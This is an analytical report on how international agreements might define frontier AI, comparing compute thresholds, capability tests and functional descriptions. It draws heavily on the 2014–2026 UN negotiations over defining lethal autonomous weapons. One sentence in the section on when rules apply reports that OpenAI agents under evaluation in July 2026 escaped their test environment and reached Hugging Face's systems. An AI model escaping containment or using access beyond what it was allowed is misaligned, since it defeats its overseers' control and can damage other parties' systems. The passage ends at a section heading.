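# Defining frontier AI in international agreements: compute thresholds, capability tests, verbal descriptions and the experience of autonomous weapons

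## What a treaty definition does and what "frontier AI" means

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. These models write software, answer questions across most fields of study and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them at very high cost. Since 2023 governments have discussed whether such models need international rules. The same abilities that make the models useful could help someone design a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and humans might lose control of the models. A treaty on frontier AI would have to specify which models it covers before it could impose any obligations. This is hard because the most capable models are surpassed every few months and the states with the most at stake are rivals.

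A treaty definition fixes what a term means for the purposes of that treaty, whatever the term means elsewhere. States rarely negotiate it as a mere matter of vocabulary. An example is the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator stepping in. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) traces seemingly technical disputes over wording in those talks to each state's interest in how many weapons a future instrument would cover.

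### Scope, trigger and obligation

Part of the difficulty is that a defined term can serve three purposes in an agreement. It can set what the agreement covers (scope), identify the fact that brings a duty into effect for a particular system or developer (trigger), or specify what the parties must or must not do (obligation).

An invented clause might read, "This agreement covers autonomous AI models. Parties shall report them to one another." Here the word "autonomous" determines which models the agreement covers. A state with a leading AI company will worry about paperwork and about revealing commercial secrets, and it will suspect its rival of leaving its best model off the list by claiming that it isn't really autonomous. Despite these worries, a state could probably accept a loosely worded clause.

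The word "autonomous" has a different effect if it moves from the scope clause to a prohibition, as in "This agreement covers AI models. Parties shall report them to one another and shall not make them autonomous." A broad reading of the word would then ban some products, possibly including an assistant that books flights unattended. Parties would also be more suspicious of their rivals, because a rival that read the word narrowly would keep building while everyone else had stopped. And the duty to report would extend to every AI model, including spam filters, because the adjective would no longer limit the scope.

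A treaty could also make autonomy a trigger for testing: "Parties shall test an AI model once it can work autonomously for eight hours." The dispute then shifts to who measures the time, on which tasks, and with what access to the model.

Real texts mix these jobs, often without settling any of them. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its scope is "frontier AI models", which it does not define. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and it asks UN members to explore an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but it does not specify the thresholds that would trigger a meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate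 them. Because the call is not binding, leaving them unspecified had little consequence for its signatories.

The gap matters more where somebody is supposed to act. That same week the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column, compares it with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Nobody has published a shared account of what an AI incident is, so it is unclear when either side ought to pick up the phone. (The two governments may of course have agreed on more in private.)

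### How developers make and run a model

The features a treaty can use to define frontier AI depend on how these systems are made. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer collects an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The software repeats this across the whole collection.

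Nobody writes knowledge of chemistry or programming into the model by hand. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that the fairly simple exercise of guessing text produces surprisingly broad abilities. It adds that a larger training run predictably improves the model's guesses, but particular abilities can appear unexpectedly.

The developer then trains the model further, a stage called post-training. This can use, for example, answers written by people, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Using the model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Inference also takes computation, and letting the same model compute for longer can often produce a better answer.

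Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. This total is an amount, like kilometres driven, whereas the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations every second would need more than 600 years to match GPT-4's training. Ten thousand such chips would need about 23 days, if they never idled.

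A rule can start to apply at several points in a model's life. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to tell before training starts whether a planned model will fall under the rules. Belfield explains that governments have looked to compute for this because developers plan it in advance, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release.

A treaty duty that begins on the day of public release would come too late for incidents that happen during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this with other incidents of the year and notes that all of them happened during testing, before the systems had reached any customer.

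### The phrase "frontier AI", 2023 to 2026

Much of the current usage of "frontier AI" goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper applied the phrase to "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The definition therefore leaves out specialised systems, even dangerous ones such as a program for finding toxic molecules. *Frontier AI Regulation* favours more targeted laws for those systems.

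The word "could" is important in the paper's definition because it is meant to let safety duties begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. According to the paper, the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet seem dangerous. Read strictly, the definition may therefore have covered no models when it was proposed, though the paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify.

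Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that binding regulation "would require a much more precise definition". They considered several candidates in an appendix and found none fully satisfying. They also quoted another definition already in use, which describes a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average of the most capable existing models and differs from them in scale, design or behaviour.

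Over time, these two definitions cover different models. If "frontier" means dangerous, a model stays in the category for as long as it remains dangerous, and the category grows with every new model that qualifies, though the paper notes that it could shrink if society's defences improved. If "frontier" means near the top of the field, models drop out as better ones overtake them, even if they are as dangerous as when they were released. A treaty drafter has to choose between these meanings, but much of the later official language leaves unclear which one is intended.

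States first agreed on a description of frontier AI in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union described it in terms of the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. They agreed to cooperate but took on no legal duties. The next summit, in Seoul, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates to 21 May 2024. By autumn 2024, Belfield was using "frontier AI" in a third way, for the models with the largest training compute yet that may also pose significant risks to national security.

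The word then entered legislation. The lawyer Jonathan Tam reports in *United States*, a survey of American rules, that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, while the mandatory proposals before Congress have yet to become law. National laws of this kind differ in what they count as frontier AI.

Heads of government took up the phrase at the UN in the leaders' call of September 2026. The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States, China, Britain or France. Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the formula about capability thresholds when he welcomed the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

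A day after the call, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". According to the White House, Xi Jinping agreed to the term later that week. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express, treats this as a rhetorical gesture that changes nothing of substance. That seems right politically, but the name matters more in a treaty. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, so a treaty on "super intelligence" would invite the argument that it covers no existing model.

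No binding treaty defines frontier AI. A news search up to 4 December 2026 found none, which is decent evidence but not proof. The newest agreement among several states that the search found is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, signed by ten countries, including the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes it as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, which is a different subject from which models are too dangerous to leave alone. In September, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) was still calling for urgent international legal efforts. The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* says the existing layer of principles, recommendations and summit declarations "supplies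 vocabulary without obligation". It is also unsettled which models that vocabulary covers.

### Three families of definition, four criteria

Proposals for defining frontier AI fall into three families. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a stated number of FLOP (Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ as an example). A capability test applies it to any model that reaches a stated result in a prescribed trial. A functional description says what a system does or can do, and the parties, or a body they appoint, decide which models fit.

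Comparing definitions requires criteria for a good one. Anderljung and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, list the usual requirements: a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. For a treaty, these requirements can be reduced to three questions, but a fourth must be added.

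An outsider should be able to check whether a given model falls under a treaty's definition, preferably before the model exists. This is harder between states than within one, because a national regulator can order a company to open its records and a foreign government usually can't.

A definition should track risk, covering dangerous models and excluding harmless ones. Anderljung and colleagues thought any definition would probably cover too many models, and they wanted broad, clear exemptions, fixed in advance, for models with no reasonable probability of having dangerous capabilities. Such exemptions would also keep the rules from overburdening small and academic developers.

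A treaty definition should still draw the line in a sensible place some years on, without a new round of negotiations. Making the definition flexible can help, but it has a drawback. Anderljung and colleagues warn that if an expert body may revise a list of dangerous capabilities, it may keep widening the list, which they call "regulatory creep". A government asked to sign a treaty with such a list will wonder what it will be bound by in ten years.

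A definition must also be acceptable to rivals. The lawyers' list omits this criterion because a parliament can impose a definition on a company that dislikes it, whereas nobody can impose a treaty on the United States or China. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. If that is right, the first and fourth criteria conflict, because a rival may refuse to grant the access that makes a definition checkable.

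Many international bodies, including the one where states discuss LAWS, decide by consensus, which means they adopt a text only if no participating state objects. Because one state can block a definition, drafters tend to choose wording that the least willing state will accept. Chatham House fears this "lowest common denominator" outcome in UN negotiations on AI. The General Assembly does not need consensus, as Bruun and colleagues point out, so a majority there could adopt a definition over American or Chinese objections. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so American and Chinese models would stay outside the rules if those two states did not join.

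## How states disagreed over defining autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2025

States have argued since 2014 over how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention contains general provisions, and separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Supporters of new rules on LAWS want another protocol or, failing that, a treaty outside the CCW. Much of the argument about which weapons the new rules would cover has been about the wording of a single sentence.

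### From expert meetings to a rolling text

In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons", and the next year a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, recommended national moratoriums. The CCW's parties then held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). At the end of 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed LAWS since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mainly of state delegations.

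At an early session, some delegations doubted that the GGE needed a definition. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, they pointed out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define nuclear weapons, and they feared that technical progress would soon make a narrow definition outdated. The comparison helps only if everyone recognises the weapon without a definition, and delegations disagreed about whether LAWS existed yet.

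In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles did not settle how to define LAWS or whether a treaty should follow. In March 2023 India asked the chair to compile all the definitions states had proposed (India, 2023), and a compilation appeared the same month. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counts submissions from 36 countries and from the Non-Aligned Movement.

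In 2023 states gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Since 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, has worked through a "rolling text", a draft he revises after each round of discussion. It opens with a working characterization of LAWS, the GGE's provisional description of these weapons.

### Three weapons to test the words on

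Two weapons that have existed for decades, both described in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), make the disputes easier to follow. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships have carried since 1980. It finds incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies which are threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without input from the crew during the engagement. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human approval.

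The third weapon is a hypothetical but ordinary drone. Its operator watches a video feed, picks out one armoured vehicle and approves it as the target. The drone then homes in on that vehicle by itself.

### "Lethal"

The mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) covers lethal autonomous weapons, and delegations have disagreed for a decade over the word "lethal". A literal reading might exclude Phalanx, which shoots at missiles, and Harpy, which attacks radars, because neither is built to target people, although a radar may well have a crew who could be killed.

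*Make It or Break It*, a report by Varella (2025) for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, names states on both sides of the disagreement over the word "lethal" at the GGE's September 2025 session. China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep the word. Brazil, Bulgaria, El Salvador, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sweden and Switzerland were among those that saw no need for it. They argued that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality, that lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy property.

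One argument for keeping the word "lethal" is procedural, since the mandate uses it. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) argues that because the CCW does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons, a discussion that strays from lethality goes against the convention's purpose.

The chair tried to keep the word "lethal" while removing most of its effect. His draft of May 2025 defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, but added that a weapon stays in the category even if someone uses it only to injure or to destroy objects. In September he dropped the definition but kept the addition, which is still in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. RSIS, a Singaporean research school that observed both sessions that year, thought opponents of the word had become willing to compromise by September.

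Phalanx and Harpy therefore clearly meet the "lethal" part of the definition. It is harder to say whether a machine that could never kill anyone, such as a drone that only fires nets, also meets it. The December clause covers a LAWS that "can be used" without loss of life, which seems to imply that the system could also be used to kill.

### "Identify", "select" and "engage"

The longest technical dispute was about which tasks a weapon must perform by itself to count. To engage a target is to attack it, and nobody contested that part. Sari traces how the rest of the wording changed:

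| Text | What the system does autonomously | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GGE report, 2019 | identification, selection *or* engagement | One task is enough |
| August 2024 | identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Systems that only assist also count |
| November 2024 | identify *and/or* select, and engage | Engagement plus one of the other two |
| May 2025 | select and engage | Identification is no longer a separate condition |
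| 5 September 2025 | identify, select and engage, with a definition of "identify" | All three; matching a target to a stored profile counts as identifying it |
| December 2025 | identify, select and engage, without that definition | All three; the meaning of "identify" is open again |

The connecting words matter as much as the verbs. With "or", a longer list of tasks makes the category larger, because there are more ways to qualify. With "and", every added task is one more condition to meet, and the category shrinks. (In early 2025 delegations that wanted "and" cited the GGE's 2019 report as their authority. As Sari notes, that report has "or".)

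If "identify" includes recognising the vehicle that the operator has chosen, the approved-target drone identifies and engages by itself but does not select. The November 2024 wording, with its "and/or", therefore covers the drone, whereas a plain "and" would not. The August 2024 wording was broader still, since its phrase about supporting these tasks could have covered software that recommends targets to a commander and never fires anything.

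The difficulty lay in the word "identify". Varella reports that in September 2025 some delegations took it to mean developing a target profile, the description of what the weapon should look for, while others took it to mean recognising something on the battlefield that fits an existing profile. Harpy does only the second, because people compile its library of radar signatures before launch. If a weapon had to develop its own profile, the category would exclude Harpy and nearly everything else in service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, warned the session that this reading would exclude many autonomous weapons.

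Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the GGE's records. The weakest is little more than detecting an object with a sensor, while the strongest is judging that something is a lawful military target, which is a legal assessment. Some delegations welcomed the word because they understood it in this legal sense, although few people would trust a machine to make that assessment.

In May 2025 the chair deleted the word "identify" from the definition, on the ground that selecting a target normally includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter formula because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting and that merging them would blur the boundary with weapons the GGE was not discussing. The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as scanning an environment and matching a person or object to a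 predetermined profile. France objected that attempts to define "identify" could fail, as attempts to define lethality had.

The December text restored the word and replaced the definition with a clause under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". This clause covers Harpy however one reads "identify". At the next session, some delegations worried that it could also cover homing missiles, since their operators arguably set the parameters of the target too.

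Sari thinks the GGE focused on the wrong question, and that a definition should say how the operator and the system divide the work of identifying and selecting targets. On this view, people choose the category of target and machines find members of it, so neither task is ever wholly automatic. That seems right, and such a definition would have made the dispute over "and" and "or" less important. But states would still have had to agree on how much the operator must do before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous.

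The term for the person who does not intervene also changed, from "human user" in the November 2024 wording, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduces, to "human operator" by September 2025. The change could matter when a commander at headquarters confirms each target while a soldier in the field launches the drones. The commander is plausibly a user of the system but perhaps not its operator. If so, the drones fall within the newer definition but not the older one, because the commander's confirmation no longer counts as intervention. Switching a weapon on does not count under either version, because both refer to intervention "in the execution of these tasks".

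### Definitions from Washington, Geneva, London and Beijing

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related categories. Operators of human-supervised weapons can watch and halt an attack, while semi-autonomous weapons, such as "fire and forget" missiles, engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

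The ICRC's wording is close to the American one. In 2015 the ICRC described autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking included intercepting, using force against or damaging it. Switzerland adopted this description word for word.

Britain set a much higher threshold for autonomy. According to Sari, its delegation told the GGE in 2018 that systems such as Phalanx can detect a target from parameters a controller has specified but cannot detect and select one by their own reasoning. By that standard, a gun that picks out its own airborne targets would not count as autonomous. France also set a high threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment, requiring that a weapon be able to modify its own programming and set its own objectives.

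China proposed the narrowest definition of all. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists the five characteristics in its position paper of April 2018:

- lethality, which China's 2022 paper explains as a sufficient lethal payload and means;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
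- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

A weapon with all five features would endanger the army that owned it. Kania points out that a system would fall outside the definition if it had a shutdown switch or some ability to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Inherently indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, so a ban on weapons with all five features would prohibit very little that states may now lawfully build. Kania also found a far broader definition in a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, covering weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

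In its 2022 paper, China used the five characteristics somewhat differently, to identify "unacceptable" systems, which it would consider banning. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as humans could suspend them at any time, and each state would decide on its own measures for these systems.

The US and China differ partly because they attach different consequences to the definition. The US directive uses the term mainly to decide which weapons need internal testing and senior review, requirements the Pentagon can accept and can waive in urgent cases. China attached its five characteristics to a possible prohibition. France and several other delegations stressed in September 2025 that a weapon is not illegal just because it fits the GGE's characterization, since the rolling text deals with prohibitions separately. States with large arsenals may still worry that a category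 agreed for discussion will later be used for a ban.

Some governments also defined autonomous weapons as only a future technology. In 2017 France and Italy took this position, while Egypt said that existing systems could be included, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*. Russia's 2022 submission called lethal autonomous weapons systems prospective weapons that did not yet exist on the battlefield. The Carnegie Endowment reports the criticism that such definitions draw attention away from the legal and ethical problems of weapons already in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that thresholds such as "full autonomy" exclude most deployed and near-term systems.

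Broad wording can instead cover too much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note critics' complaint that the language the United States has submitted to the UN could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The UN disarmament office's page *What are LAWS?* lists landmines among weapons with autonomous functions, but the GGE has treated them as a matter for an existing CCW protocol. The December 2025 text allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but does not name any.

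### The three weapons under four definitions

The table below applies four of these wordings to the three weapons. The answers are interpretations of the texts, and a government lawyer could contest several of them.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | ICRC (2015) | China (2018) | GGE text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, ship's defence gun | Yes; human-supervised if the crew can halt it | Yes | No | Yes, unless excluded later |
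| Harpy, radar-hunting munition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless excluded later |
| Drone homing on an approved target | No; semi-autonomous | No, on the natural reading | No | Probably not, but open to dispute |

A weapon falls outside China's definition if it fails any one of the conditions, and each of these weapons does. Phalanx engages only targets that fit its settings and Harpy only those that match its library, so neither attacks regardless of target. The drone attacks only the vehicle its operator approved. The British view of 2018 would also exclude Phalanx and presumably Harpy. Russia's would exclude any weapon already on the battlefield.

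The drone is hard to classify in the last column. Its operator selected the vehicle, so the drone does not perform all three tasks alone. But if approving a vehicle amounts to setting "the parameters of the target", then under the December clause that approval does not exclude the drone from the category.

The drone's classification also depends on its settings. Sari writes that a homing weapon begins to resemble Harpy if the user lets it attack any member of a class of targets within a search area. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission requires. An inspector who examined the drone before a battle could not tell whether it would count as autonomous during the fighting. This is a serious weakness because the first criterion for a treaty definition is that outsiders can check it.

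The American and ICRC columns are the same for all three weapons. Yet the ICRC has called for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, and the US State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating one.

### Delay or military concern

The Carnegie Endowment attributes the continued dispute over wording to different understandings of autonomy, which can mean what a machine can do unaided, something like cognition or intent, or the absence of a supervising human. Blanchard and Goussac, who draw partly on a 2022 comparison of definitions by Taddeo and Blanchard, add the limits of the available forums and the loss of trust among states. They conclude from confidential interviews with diplomats that national positions are more nuanced than the public debate, which can look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

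Campaigners suspect some states of trying to delay or weaken binding rules. Varella accepts that some defenders of the word "lethal" may have a genuine technical interest, but wonders whether others want to prolong the debate so that negotiations never start, or to produce an instrument that covers very little. Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, had already accused heavily militarised states of blocking binding rules. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, reports that the GGE excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society from its final day in May 2023 at Russia's insistence. Kania interprets China's position as deliberately ambiguous, allowing Beijing to support a ban in public while its armed forces keep developing the weapons.

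The governments concerned gave military reasons. China warned in 2022 that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. According to Breaking Defense, the United States feared that a treaty would hinder useful and even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it. The United States has also argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. It never accepted that there was a gap in the law, and its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the existing law of war a robust framework for regulating all weapons.

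Outsiders can't easily tell whether a state is worried about its missiles or playing for time, because in either case it would ask for another round of drafting. Comparing what a government says in Geneva with the terms its own forces use helps a little. The Pentagon's directive already treated fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous before the December 2025 text appeared, so an American objection to wording that might include them would be consistent with its own practice. China's five characteristics differ from the definition in its own military dictionary, which suggests that it designed them for negotiation, though Kania cautions that the dictionary is old and that Chinese military thinking has moved on. Even if a state wrote its definition to protect a weapons programme, that would not show that it meant to stall the talks.

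In September 2025, 42 states, 39 of them CCW parties, declared in a joint statement that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for moving towards negotiations. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland helped to write the statement, and Germany, France and Pakistan joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not. The 39 made up less than a third of the CCW's parties, and under the consensus rule even a large majority could not have started negotiations on its own.

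At the same session Austria warned that adopting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion for decades. The United States replied that states needed both quality and consensus and that the GGE could achieve them. The GGE had two sessions left in 2026 to agree on a text.

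## The working characterization of September 2026 and what it settled

At the last session of its three-year mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the GGE agreed on the wording it had been debating. It adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 of that report contains the working characterization of LAWS. Eleven weeks later, the parties to the CCW had this agreed wording but still did not open negotiations on a binding treaty. This is good evidence that the lack of a definition was not what had held up the talks.

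### From the December draft to paragraph 25

The adopted report has the number CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The wording quoted here comes from earlier drafts and from a statement that the chair read into the record a few hours before adoption, so the odd word may differ in the report itself. Speech-recognition software made the UN's transcripts of the debates, and they are not official records. (In one of them Ireland opposes introducing "design 2", which must be "designed to".)

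UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, the chair's suggestions of 31 August on paragraph 25 alone, and a revised report of 3 September. The June version, which Sari (2026) quotes, replaced "a human operator" with "a human operating the system". Sub-paragraph A, the December clause on target parameters that some delegations feared would cover homing missiles, changed more. By the final session it had two sentences. One keeps a weapon in the category when people have chosen only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The other excludes a weapon when people have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, and therefore excludes "fire and forget" missiles.

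In the final week, delegations argued about what a "group of targets" is. If an operator sends a drone that can hit only the four tanks she has seen and approved on a certain road, she has selected the targets, but if it can hit any tanks that turn up there, the drone selects them. The chair proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Bangladesh's objection that this might still let a machine pick individuals within a category. Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets". Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland supported Brazil, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon flies.

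South Korea suggested keeping the chair's phrase and agreeing on what it meant, and the chair did roughly that. On 4 September, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, he said the phrase refers to a grouping, such as a particular formation, determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack. A system that itself picks objects from within a class of targets stays in the category. His explanation includes no limit on time or distance.

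### How the chair reached consensus

Some delegations wanted to define LAWS by what a weapon is designed to do, or by its primary function. The chair recorded that the GGE had considered such proposals and not adopted them. Instead, the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterization. This matters for a weapon such as a loitering munition that normally requires operator approval for each strike but has a mode that doesn't. Under a design test, the manufacturer could argue that it built the munition for supervised use, whereas a capability test covers the munition because the unsupervised mode exists.

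The dispute over the word "lethal" ended in a compromise that the chair called "a single package". South Korea had asked for the phrase "with lethal force" in the main sentence. New Zealand replied that the text would then have to make clear that "lethal" describes what the weapon can do, since a given attack may only injure people or destroy objects. The chair's statement that "is capable of" also governs "the manner of engagement" suggests that the compromise met New Zealand's condition. The final text kept both the word "lethal" and sub-paragraph B, under which a weapon stays in the category even if someone uses it without killing. Because each side accepted the other's provision as part of the package, neither can fairly cite its own provision alone.

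Sub-paragraph C of the December draft of the GGE on LAWS made the characterization "without prejudice to any future understanding", so any state can accept the wording now and contest it later.

The chair's spoken understandings settled meanings without reopening the text, but it is less clear how much weight they carry. After reading them out, he asked whether anyone wished to speak. Only Türkiye did, and it began by saying it would not discuss paragraph 25. A state that later disliked the chair's reading could say it had agreed to the paragraph but not to his explanation.

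Türkiye then read its own statement into the record. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. It added that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, or the basis for one, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. Statements like this let a government support a text while limiting what its support means. The chair then suspended the meeting until 7.30 that evening and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that treats a meeting as still on the same day after it has passed its deadline. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the meeting actually ended in the early hours of 5 September.

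### The blinding-laser definition

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers uses the kind of purpose test that the GGE rejected. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with glasses, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. Armies could therefore keep laser rangefinders and target designators, even though these can damage the eyes of a soldier who looks into the beam. A separate article excludes blinding as a side effect of legitimate military use from the ban. The protocol also sets a numerical threshold. Blindness counts as seriously disabling if visual acuity falls below 20/200, which roughly means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200.

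A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have covered equipment that armies used daily, and they would hardly have accepted it. The 1995 definition was narrow and came with a binding prohibition, while the 2026 characterization is much broader and came with no new obligations. These cases are consistent with the idea that states will accept a broad definition when it carries few obligations, though two cases prove little.

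### What the wording settled

Paragraph 25 resolved several older disputes. A weapon stays in the category even if people compile its target library before launch, so the category includes the radar-hunting Harpy but not a drone that can only home on one approved vehicle. A weapon with a switchable autonomous mode seems to count whichever mode is on, which makes it easier for an inspector to classify before a battle.

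The exclusion for pre-selected targets partly undoes that last gain, because it depends on what the people behind a particular attack have determined. For example, a crew might have a munition that can hunt for any tank in an area but send it after one identified tank. The main sentence includes the munition because of what it can do, while the exclusion arguably removes it because of how the crew is using it. The chair asked delegations to read the two sentences of sub-paragraph A "together and consistently", but an inspector could not tell from that which sentence prevails.

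The GGE also left open how much human involvement the law requires. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published the week before the session, Sari predicted that "context-appropriate" human judgement and control would survive without a definition. He thought this was tolerable because a shallow definition could mislead the states that had to apply it.

### What the GGE deleted

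Most of the concessions made to reach consensus were in the paragraphs about what states must do. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC had called paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states to keep the July draft as a baseline, but much of that draft was gone within the week.

| Provision in an earlier draft | What happened to it |
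|---|---|
| States shall not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with the law of war | The chair removed it on 3 September |
| Forces may use LAWS only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | Gone by the July draft |
| LAWS must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Still in the July draft, absent from the final report |
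| The rules apply to design and development as well as use | The final report has no reference to design and development |
| Commanders must have due regard for ethical considerations | Absent from the final report |
| Human control must ensure compliance with international law in general | Narrowed to the law of war |

The losses from the final report are as Human Rights Watch lists them, and it names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. (The chair later described the last item as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider.)

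The chair dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because it was hard to word duties in a text that isn't a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. But "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text.

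### The Review Conference of November 2026

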